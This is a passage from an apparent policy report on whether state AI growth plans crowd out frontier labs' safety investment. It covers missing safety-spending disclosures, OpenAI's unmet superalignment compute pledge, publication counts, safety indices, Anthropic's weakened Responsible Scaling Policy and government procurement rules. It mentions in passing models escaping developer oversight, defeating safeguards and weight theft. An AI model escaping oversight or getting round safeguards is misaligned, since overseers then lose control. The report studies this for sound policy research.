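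Most testing money does little for alignment research, because a test can show that a model behaves badly in certain conditions without showing how to train one that doesn't. Grants can support that research directly. In July 2025 Britain's institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers, with contributions from companies including Amazon and Anthropic. The public money appears to have crowded in private money for the kind of safety work that customers are least likely to pay for, although Anthropic already employed alignment researchers and might otherwise have spent its contribution on the same problems in-house, in which case its share would add very little. Grants are more likely to produce additional research when they go to university researchers who had no other source of money. To measure how much research the grants added, the institute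 could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one and see how much alignment research each group did afterwards. The same method wouldn't work for CAISI's testing, because labs that agreed to a government test probably already treated safety differently from labs that turned one down.

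## What labs disclose about safety spending, staff and output

An outsider can't tell whether a government grant or a free test has replaced a lab's own work without knowing what the lab was already spending on that work. No frontier lab appears to publish this figure. Anthropic and two Chinese AI companies have recently disclosed their finances to sell shares, and these disclosures show fairly well how much they spend on research overall. Outsiders still have to guess how much of that goes to safety from promises, publications and outside scores.

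### What the accounts separate

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. An American company gives investors this document before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a blog post. On the cover, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors might expect such a company to report how much it spends on that purpose.

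The cost figures that journalists and analysts have drawn from Anthropic's IPO filing don't include one for safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent that amount in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, adds that most of the spending went to research and development and, by the company's estimate, less than a third went to serving customers. Research and development therefore took more than $4.4 billion of compute in six months. The published totals would be the same whether Anthropic gave 1% of that to safety (about $45 million) or 5% (over $220 million).

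The two Chinese companies, Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses abroad) and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, used their listing documents to break down their spending by category. It did the same for Anthropic using press reports that predate the S-1.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
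|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Counted with staff | 27% | 15% |
| Safety | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure |

Anthropic's column is the least certain, but later figures support it. Epoch AI's two compute estimates total $6.8 billion for 2025. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor profile that uses an amended version of the S-1, gives $4.381 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of that year. That leaves about $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, which is plausible after roughly $2 billion in the third.

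Safety spending would be large enough to report. If Z.ai gave 5% of its research compute to safety, that share would be worth about $9 million, as much as it spent on compute for all its customers, a figure investors can work out from its listing document. The companies leave safety spending out of their reports because nobody requires them to include it. Under accounting rules, companies sort costs by type or by broad function. From 2027, a new American rule will make listed companies break down their expenses further, but into items such as pay and depreciation, so an alignment researcher's salary would still be combined with everyone else's.

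Most research compute is also hard to categorize. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. Those runs took only 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Safety experiments are part of that remainder, which was about $4.5 billion at OpenAI. In principle, the remainder sets an upper limit on most of the lab's safety compute, but a limit of 90% doesn't help determine whether the true figure is 1% or 20%.

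Some safety work isn't in the research budget. The filters that screen users' questions and a model's answers run whenever somebody uses the model, so their computing cost is part of the cost of serving customers. In early 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that one such system, called Constitutional Classifiers, raised the compute needed to run a model by about 24%. A later version reduced this to about 1%. If serving a model cost $2 billion without the filters, the first version would add about $480 million and the later one about $20 million. An auditor who saw only those totals would mistake the efficiency gain for a near-total cut in safeguards.

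Labs can also lose revenue when they turn customers away or delay a launch for safety reasons. Safety investment, as defined here, doesn't include that loss. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic would lose that revenue, between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, if it caught and removed them all. Much of it may be unrelated to dangerous use, since a customer can break commercial terms just by reselling access.

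Share sales also change how a lab wants to present these costs. A lab gains by making its safety work look large in a blog post, but in a prospectus it has to reassure investors who want a return. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by a writer who follows the company, finds that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic also warns investors of political backlash over its safety views, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A company in that position has some reason not to volunteer a safety figure, even one it is proud of.

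Suppliers' financial disclosures can fill some gaps in what a lab reveals about its computing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces several of Anthropic's purchases this way, including an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month that appears in SpaceX's prospectus. SpaceX knows how much computing it has rented out, but it has no reason to know, or to tell its investors, whether Anthropic is using the chips to train models or test them.

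Outsiders lack even the totals for the other leading labs. The public knows about OpenAI's finances mainly from leaks and press reports. Alphabet and Alibaba include their AI labs in much larger company accounts, and DeepSeek is private.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would give this work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, which is probably the closest a frontier lab has come to publicly committing a share of its resources to safety.

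Journalists often shortened this to 20% of OpenAI's compute, which is a much bigger promise. The words "to date" limited the pledge to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its capacity grew at the same rate and the team kept a fifth of the 2023 capacity throughout, OpenAI would have kept its promise, but the team's share of total compute would have fallen to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

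OpenAI seems not to have given its Superalignment team the compute it promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute and never gave it the promised amount. OpenAI hasn't published how much the team received, so outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall was.

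The episode is fairly good evidence that commercial work can take resources from alignment research at a frontier lab, as the two-task model predicts when both need the same chips. It tells us little about plan targets, because OpenAI dissolved the team fourteen months before the American government published its AI Action Plan. The CHIPS Act was already law, but chip plants still under construction could hardly have affected how OpenAI divided its existing chips. After ChatGPT, OpenAI also had plenty of reasons to favour its products without state encouragement.

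Leike's complaint also suggests that the missing data exist. If a company turns down a team's request for chips, someone is deciding who gets them and presumably keeping a record. A lab could roughly estimate the share of its compute that goes to safety by adding up the chip-hours it gave each safety team, though it would have to decide how to count work that other teams did partly for safety.

Staff numbers have the same definition problem. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of very advanced AI and that only about 16 were left. This was his own count, based on his own definition of the group. That same month Rohin Shah, a leader of Google DeepMind's equivalent team, said any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible for its size, excluding people who worked on the safety of current products.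 When a manager's estimate of his own team spans 20 people, an outside comparison between labs won't detect a change of five.

### Counting publications

Labs do publish research, and anyone can count it. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 from Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. A Google language model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if its probability of being about safety was above one half, then fitted a curve to each lab's results to estimate how safety's share had changed over time.

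The share of publications about safety was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. It was falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three, and Finke calls that trend "very robust". All three labs operate under the same American growth policies (DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google), so a national plan can't easily explain why their shares moved in different directions. But publication counts may not measure safety work well enough to support even that conclusion.

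The samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years are about six a year, so in an average year, moving one post to another category changes the safety share by 17 percentage points. The model classified items by title alone, so a post announcing a new product would count as no safety work even if half of it described tests for dangerous capabilities. The three collections also contain different kinds of work. DeepMind includes routine papers in its index, while OpenAI seems to save its blog for work it wants people to notice.

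Finke's count in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also missed some of Anthropic's safety work. A reader of the version posted to a discussion forum pointed out that it left out many alignment posts that Anthropic publishes on a separate site, and Finke agreed that a second version should add them. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts to that site over time, this alone could produce a downward trend.

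Another reader's more basic objection was that labs publish much of their safety work but rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better language model, so safety's share of publications overstates its share of research. Suppose a lab finishes 95 capability projects and 5 safety projects in a year, and publishes 5 of the capability projects and 4 of the safety projects. Safety makes up 5% of its projects but 44% of its publications. If the lab then publishes 7 marketing posts about the same capability work, safety's share of publications falls to 25%, even though the lab's research hasn't changed. Finke suspects that something like this happened at Anthropic as its coding product became popular.

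Publishing policy distorts DeepMind's figure the other way. DeepMind does a lot of work in biology, weather and other sciences, which it can publish without helping a competitor's chatbot, and those papers make safety look like a smaller part of its output. Finke suggested that successful capability research might still appear after six months or so, so a researcher who waited could count it. The reader who had raised the objection thought most of it never would. If that reader is right, more careful counting wouldn't help much, because most of the successful capability research that belongs in the denominator stays secret.

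A count of publications could still help track the absolute amount of safety research. A drop from twenty alignment papers a year to three would be worth asking a lab about, whatever share of its total output those papers made up. But if the count were a target, a lab could easily meet it by splitting one paper into four.

### Scores from outside groups

Finke considers the AI Safety Index a much better measure. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI. A panel of experts grades companies on criteria such as risk assessment, safety plans and how much they share with the public. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, xAI and Meta from the US and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba from China, all got a D or a D-minus.

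National plans, including China's deployment targets, are unlikely to be the main reason for the grades, though a plan could still have moved each of them a little. xAI and Meta did about as badly as the three Chinese labs, even though the American government had set no higher targets for them than for Anthropic. Grades differed as much between labs in the same country as between the two countries.

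The grades measure policies and disclosure more than spending. A lab could raise its grade without spending much, by publishing an internal safety plan or answering the institute's questions, while doubling its interpretability budget might not change its grade. Chinese labs may also lose marks because their regulators handle some matters privately. A company that gives test results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, without publishing them would look less careful to a panel that relies mostly on public evidence.

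Academics at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. Stanford HAI reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed especially little about training data, the effects of their models after release, and compute. Outsiders would need the compute figures to calculate the share used for safety.

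The fall of 18 points can't be attributed to a race for growth just because it happened in the year when the United States published its AI Action Plan and China its AI Plus opinions. The 2025 index used revised questions and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages cover different sets of companies and questions. The averages also don't measure safety investment. A lab that believes it is in a race may hide its compute figures so that rivals can't copy it, and still spend as much on safety as before. The fall does mean that there is less evidence on labs' spending just as governments have begun setting targets for the industry.

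### What a before-and-after test would need

Economists would want to apply the difference-in-differences method from the sulphur dioxide study to labs that are more and less exposed to a plan. The estimate is

effect = (change in safety share at more exposed labs) − (change in safety share at less exposed labs)

Suppose the safety share falls from 6% to 4% at the exposed labs, and from 5% to 4.5% at the others over the same period. The smaller drop at the other labs suggests that the exposed labs' share would have fallen by half a point without the plan. The plan would then account for the remaining 1.5 points, which would be share crowding out.

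The subtraction works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the plan, and frontier labs were on different trends well before these plans. By one estimate (You), Anthropic's compute spending has roughly quadrupled each year since 2023, while OpenAI's has tripled. If both labs started with 5% of their compute on safety and doubled that amount every year, Anthropic's share would be 2.5% after one year and OpenAI's would be 3.3%. If a researcher had classed Anthropic as the more exposed lab, the formula would show a loss of 0.8 percentage points even if the plan had no effect.

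Researchers usually check for this by looking at several years of data from before the policy. For frontier labs, most of that data isn't public.

| What the test needs | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending, on one definition for every lab | No figures | Staff cost, compute and outside contracts for safety, with a rule for work that also improves the product |
| Total research spending | Partial figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai | Comparable accounts for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and DeepSeek |
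| Several periods before and after a plan | Anthropic's half-year totals on either side of the AI Action Plan; the Chinese companies' totals up to mid-2025 or September 2025 | A safety figure for any of those periods |
| Each lab's exposure to the plan | Some contracts, subsidies and state shareholdings | The part of its revenue, compute and capital that depends on the plan |
| Enough labs to tell a plan from chance | A handful in each country | Nothing that disclosure could supply |

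Anthropic's figures for the first halves of 2025 and 2026 fall on either side of the American plan, which came out in July 2025. Its compute and infrastructure expense grew by a factor of 3.8 between those periods. Safety spending would have had to rise from about $117 million to $447 million to stay at 5% of that expense. Even if Anthropic released its safety spending on compute for both periods, nobody could attribute a change to the plan, because revenue grew fourteenfold over the same year, which would disrupt any company's budget with or without government encouragement.

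The Chinese labs Z.ai and MiniMax are a better pair to compare. They listed within days of each other, under the same rules and national plan, but their exposure to the plan differs greatly. Z.ai sells mostly inside China, where it adapted its models to domestic chips to win public contracts. MiniMax gets most of its revenue abroad, much of it from consumer apps. Local officials who want more agents in government offices therefore have more to offer Z.ai. If Z.ai's safety share fell after the AI Plus opinions of August 2025 while MiniMax's held steady, that would suggest crowding out.

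The listing documents give a baseline for this comparison, since Z.ai's figures run to June 2025 and MiniMax's to September. Z.ai's total is slightly too low because its research compute figure covers payments to outside providers but not its own machines, as Denain and Wu explain. This matters less if Z.ai reports the same way each year. The missing safety figure is a much bigger problem. With only one lab on each side, a big new video model at MiniMax could also outweigh the plan's effect.

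### Comparing labs under different plans

Comparing an American lab with a Chinese one gives more variation in state plans but introduces other differences, some of them enormous. In the periods that Epoch AI covers, Anthropic spent about $2.20 for every dollar of revenue, MiniMax about $5.90 and Z.ai about $11.60. A lab that depends on its next round of investment to pay its staff will probably cut work that doesn't help it raise money, including some safety research. If Z.ai spends less on safety than Anthropic, a shortage of cash would be the first explanation to consider.

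The labs also differ in who owns and controls them. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic has the power to elect most of its board, and the company's founders will hold just over half the votes on most other matters. They could choose to spend more on safety than an ordinary shareholder would like, though Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Some of Z.ai's money comes from state-backed funds, whose managers may care about a city's industrial goals as well as returns. A plan reaches Z.ai partly through its owners, so adjusting the figures for ownership would remove some of the effect the test is supposed to measure.

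Distance from the frontier is the hardest difference to deal with, because it changes how much safety work a lab needs to do. Denain and Wu note that a company behind the leaders can learn from them what works and skip many costly experiments. They find some support for this at MiniMax, which puts a larger part of its research compute into final training runs, but not at Z.ai. Their estimates have wide margins of error. A follower may also be able to skip some safety research, for example by copying a published method for training models to refuse dangerous requests. If its model is clearly weaker than one that has already passed a test for biological-weapons capability, it has some excuse for running a shorter test. A follower could therefore have a lower safety share without its model being more dangerous, at least until it catches up or releases the model's weights for anyone to modify.

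Chinese labs are on average behind the best American ones, earn less, have less computing power, and work under a government with explicit deployment targets. Any of these could lower their safety spending, and nearly every Chinese lab on the list has all of them, so comparing more labs from the same two countries won't separate their effects. Following each lab over time would help more, because its owners and its distance from the frontier usually change more slowly than a government's plans.

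Labs would have to publish new figures to show whether safety's share of their resources changes after a state plan. Disclosure laws have so far done little to require this, since they mostly concern procedures and incidents. A lab could start by publishing a narrow and a broad figure for safety's share of both compute and staff cost every six months. The narrow figure would include only work with no clear use in the product, such as most interpretability research and tests for weapons capabilities. The broad figure would add training that makes a model both safer and easier to sell. The two could differ widely, perhaps 3% against 15%, and labs would disagree about borderline cases. But a lab that kept its own definitions fixed could show whether its narrow share had changed after a plan, and that share would be much harder to inflate by relabelling product work.

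## The reasons labs give for changing their safety commitments

As long as labs keep their safety spending private, their own explanations are the most direct evidence of why they do more or less safety work. A lab's managers know why they rewrote a safety policy, while outside economists have to infer the reasons. But managers also want to defend the company, and pressure from rivals and the government is a more flattering explanation than a desire for revenue. Their statements are more credible when they embarrass the lab or when a false statement could get it sued. The dates of policy changes also help test these explanations, since a government plan can't have caused a change that came before it.

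The best-documented change is at Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. For more than two years, the policy included a promise to stop development if safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic cited the political climate as one reason.

### What Anthropic had promised

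The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards before going further. It called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, which is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 includes filters on questions and answers and protection for the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined.

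Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised that the company would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But the promise had always had an exception, which grew over time, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was unconditional.

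### What version 3.0 replaced

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | Pause if safeguards aren't ready, unless a rival is going ahead without them | No general promise to pause; promises to delay depend on what rivals do |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Required at higher levels of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
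| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain in writing how it has dealt with the risk | No requirement until a higher threshold |
| Plans and reports | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A public list of safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself on, and a Risk Report every three to six months |

The remaining promises to delay are narrow. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), issued in July, they apply only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If no rival is close to having such a model, Anthropic will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safeguards before going ahead. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has two close rivals and only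 one of them can make the argument, which seems at least as likely as the other two cases.

Version 3.0 didn't remove any of Anthropic's existing safeguards, so it affects safety investment through incentives rather than through a direct cut. A lab will spend a lot to finish its safeguards on time if it expects to lose a billion dollars for every month they are late, but it may spend less if it expects only to give itself a poor grade in public. In the two-task model, this is a fall in r, the reward for safety work. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its new safety goals, which would also have given outsiders a figure to check.

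### Anthropic's three reasons

In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it is hard to persuade people with uncertain evidence.

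The second reason Anthropic gives is that governments have moved slowly on safety and policy has shifted "toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". It later refers to an "anti-regulatory political climate". This is about as close as a frontier lab has come to blaming growth policy for a weaker safety commitment. But the announcement doesn't mention any plan, target, subsidy or contract, including the AI Action Plan, which was seven months old by then. Anthropic complains that the government failed to act on safety, not that officials pressed it to grow faster.

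The third reason is that no company can provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which says that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model's weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Only the second reason is directly about government policy, although a government that took AI risks more seriously could also have helped with security. The ambiguity comes from the state of testing, and it was already a problem before Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. On 10 February, in a log of updates to that policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

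### Karnofsky's defence and GovAI's assessment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it in a personal capacity, and he gives politics a smaller role than the announcement does. He says the poor prospects for regulation were already known, and that the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws in the policy. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, five months before the AI Action Plan, so the plan can't have prompted his effort. By February, however, the new Trump administration had already revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety.

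Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when it set a goal that was difficult but achievable. He says Anthropic's researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy required models to resist attempts to get around their safeguards. If he is right, a safety target led a frontier lab to invest more in safety, even though the target was voluntary.

Karnofsky also thinks the policy distorted Anthropic's work. The company put so much effort into a few measures against weight theft that it may have neglected duller security work that protects against more kinds of attack. Chinese officials did something similar when they cleaned up the pollutant that counted towards promotion. Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the higher thresholds, because crossing one could have forced Anthropic to pause, possibly for years. He doesn't think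 this pressure led the company to make unreasonable judgements.

These admissions are fairly credible because they don't flatter Anthropic. His argument against a unilateral pause is more convenient for the company. He expects that rivals would see a pause as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look alarmist because the evidence is so ambiguous. Williams and Freund agree that the competitive problem is real, but they think a pause would have been a credible warning that might have led others to act. Gan's race model also suggests that a lab can reduce the risk somewhat by slowing down on its own.

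Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it. They like the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They worry that other labs will weaken their own promises without adding similar reports. They say they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, version 3.0 changed what Anthropic said more than what it would have done, and the political climate affected its behaviour less than the change in policy suggests.

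Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. It clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but none of the revisions restored the general promise to do so. It also gave the trust that elects most of its board the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. For example, if a chip shortage would cut the yearly improvement in AI systems from ninefold to threefold, but automated researchers bring it back to ninefold, this doesn't cross the threshold under version 3.4 because overall progress hasn't sped up. It would cross only if the models could also replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic's notes on the four revisions give technical and organisational reasons and don't mention politics.

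### What other labs have said

Other American labs had already said their safety commitments could depend on what rivals did. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly. Both clauses are about competitors rather than government growth plans.

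Labs mention national competitiveness when they want something from governments. When Meta introduced its safety framework in February 2025, it said openly released models were essential to American technological leadership, economic growth and national security. The next month, OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked for relief from state AI laws in a submission for the AI Action Plan. In July 2025 Arthur Mensch, the head of the French lab Mistral, signed a letter from European executives asking for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act, partly to protect competitiveness. By making these arguments, labs help create the political climate that they later describe as a constraint.

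At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, agreed to set risk thresholds. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a separate set of safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to manage risks, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and do research on frontier safety. They didn't set a level of danger at which they would stop, so a company that later did less safety work would have no clear promise to withdraw or explain.

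The signing came eight months before the AI Plus opinions, so the companies weren't responding to the 70% target. But the state was involved, since the planning agency and the industry ministry had backed the alliance from its start in 2017. Even if no Chinese company has made a statement like Anthropic's, state plans could still have an effect. A Chinese company would take a much greater risk by publicly blaming a Five-Year Plan for weaker safeguards than an American company does by calling its country's politics "anti-regulatory" in a blog post.

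### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe its political position again in October 2026, in the prospectus for its share sale. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic warned of investigations and of worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions, in addition to the political backlash mentioned earlier. Anthropic had some reason to expect this, since it was already in court with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

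If these fears are justified, a government can penalize a lab for arguing for safety. Because the penalty is for what Anthropic says in public, the company could avoid much of the danger by lobbying less, without cutting any research. Disclosure is harder to separate from safety work. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes a warning that regulators could use the company's disclosures to treat it more strictly than less transparent competitors. This gives Anthropic a reason to make its published reports less informative, even though version 3.0 relies on them to make up for the dropped promise to pause.

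A company that lists a risk factor doesn't necessarily expect it to happen, though. Lawyers list almost everything that might go wrong, because leaving something out can lead to a lawsuit. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic thinks retaliation is possible, but not that the company has changed its behaviour as a result. Anthropic told investors that it expects to keep advocating regulation, even though the rules it supports could slow its growth relative to competitors.

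### Calls for rules on pace

Some people inside the labs want governments to remove the competitive pressure. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

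The letter shows that senior people at rival labs explain the race the same way Anthropic does. Their agreement is some evidence for the explanation, but all the labs have an interest in giving it, because it lets each of them blame others for how fast it moves.

Amodei's requests grew over the year. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had supported only transparency rules because nothing more was possible. The political climate may well have limited what the company asked for, but in 2024 Anthropic had also opposed an early draft of SB 1047, a stronger California safety bill. The legislature passed an amended version that year, and the governor vetoed it. Lansing points out that Anthropic later endorsed a much weaker law.

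By September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was calling for labs to slow down and blaming "commercial incentives" for the danger of a race to the bottom. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed binding rules for frontier labs that would go further than the voluntary White House Accord. Labs would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

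Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the company proposing them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival and both have to wait 75 days before using their new models, Anthropic stays three months ahead and can keep selling its existing products while it waits.

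However, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also responded favourably to the September essay, and neither has an obvious interest in keeping Anthropic ahead. A wait before using much stronger models would mainly burden the leading labs rather than small newcomers. The rules may benefit Anthropic and still be necessary.

### Policy as a cause or an excuse

This testimony is consistent with two explanations. Policy focused on growth may have changed what labs were willing to promise. Or rivals and investors may already have been forcing the change, with politics giving the labs a respectable reason for it.

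The timing of these changes fits pressure from rivals better than it fits politics. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors in October 2024, while Biden was still president. Before the AI Action Plan came out, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added their own clauses and Karnofsky had begun his effort. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, for reasons unrelated to politics. Even in the introduction to the current style of policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace of development if a careful lab paused alone.

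There is less evidence about investors. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that shareholders may complain if Anthropic holds back a model while OpenAI releases a stronger one. But Anthropic sold shares to the public nine months after version 3.0, so those shareholders can't have forced the change. Private investors could have, though there is no public evidence that they did. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, who joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and became a whistleblower, also attributed the pressure to competitors. He said the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

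The two readings overlap, because a government can stop rivals from undercutting a careful lab. If the law had required every lab to pause when its safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could have kept its promise without falling behind. So the lack of binding rules probably mattered a lot. To judge the separate effect of a growth plan, we have to imagine a government that neither promoted AI nor regulated it. Labs would still have raced, the tests would have been just as ambiguous, and the weights would have been just as hard to protect. Anthropic would probably have dropped its promise anyway, though perhaps later, since a lab loses less by weakening a safety policy when officials mainly want growth.

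Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders want to pass an AI bill. If the political climate was the main obstacle, some labs should start making stricter promises again as it improves. The months before any bill passes will be the most informative, because rivals will still be free to go ahead without safeguards. A lab that waits until the law binds everyone was probably more worried about its competitors than about the political climate.

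## What procurement and release rules require of labs

Some rules already bind frontier labs, either by law or as a condition of selling to a government. The incentives these rules create are easier to identify than those created by plan targets, because the rules usually specify what a lab must do and the consequences of refusing. It is harder to tell whether compliance requires any safety work or only paperwork.

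Many of these rules mention safety, but most concern what a model tells its users, where its data goes, or how well its owner keeps hackers out. Few concern dangerous capabilities or loss of control, where a model escapes its developer's oversight. A lab could meet every rule on political neutrality and data handling without employing any researchers to work on dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

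### What American agencies ask of suppliers

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the terms on which civilian agencies use and buy AI. Its April 2025 memorandum on use, M-25-21, sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, as the National Law Review explains. One example is a system that helps decide who receives a benefit. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its effects on people, and stop using it if it falls short. These duties fall on the agency, so a lab may have to answer questions but doesn't have to study anything new about its model.

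OMB's companion memorandum on buying, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, has applied to new purchases since about October 2025. It stops suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Management and Budget adopted Memorandum*, favours AI developed in the United States. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *OMB releases guidance to advance federal AI acquisition* notes that the memorandum excludes intelligence agencies and national security systems, where a model's more dangerous abilities would matter most.

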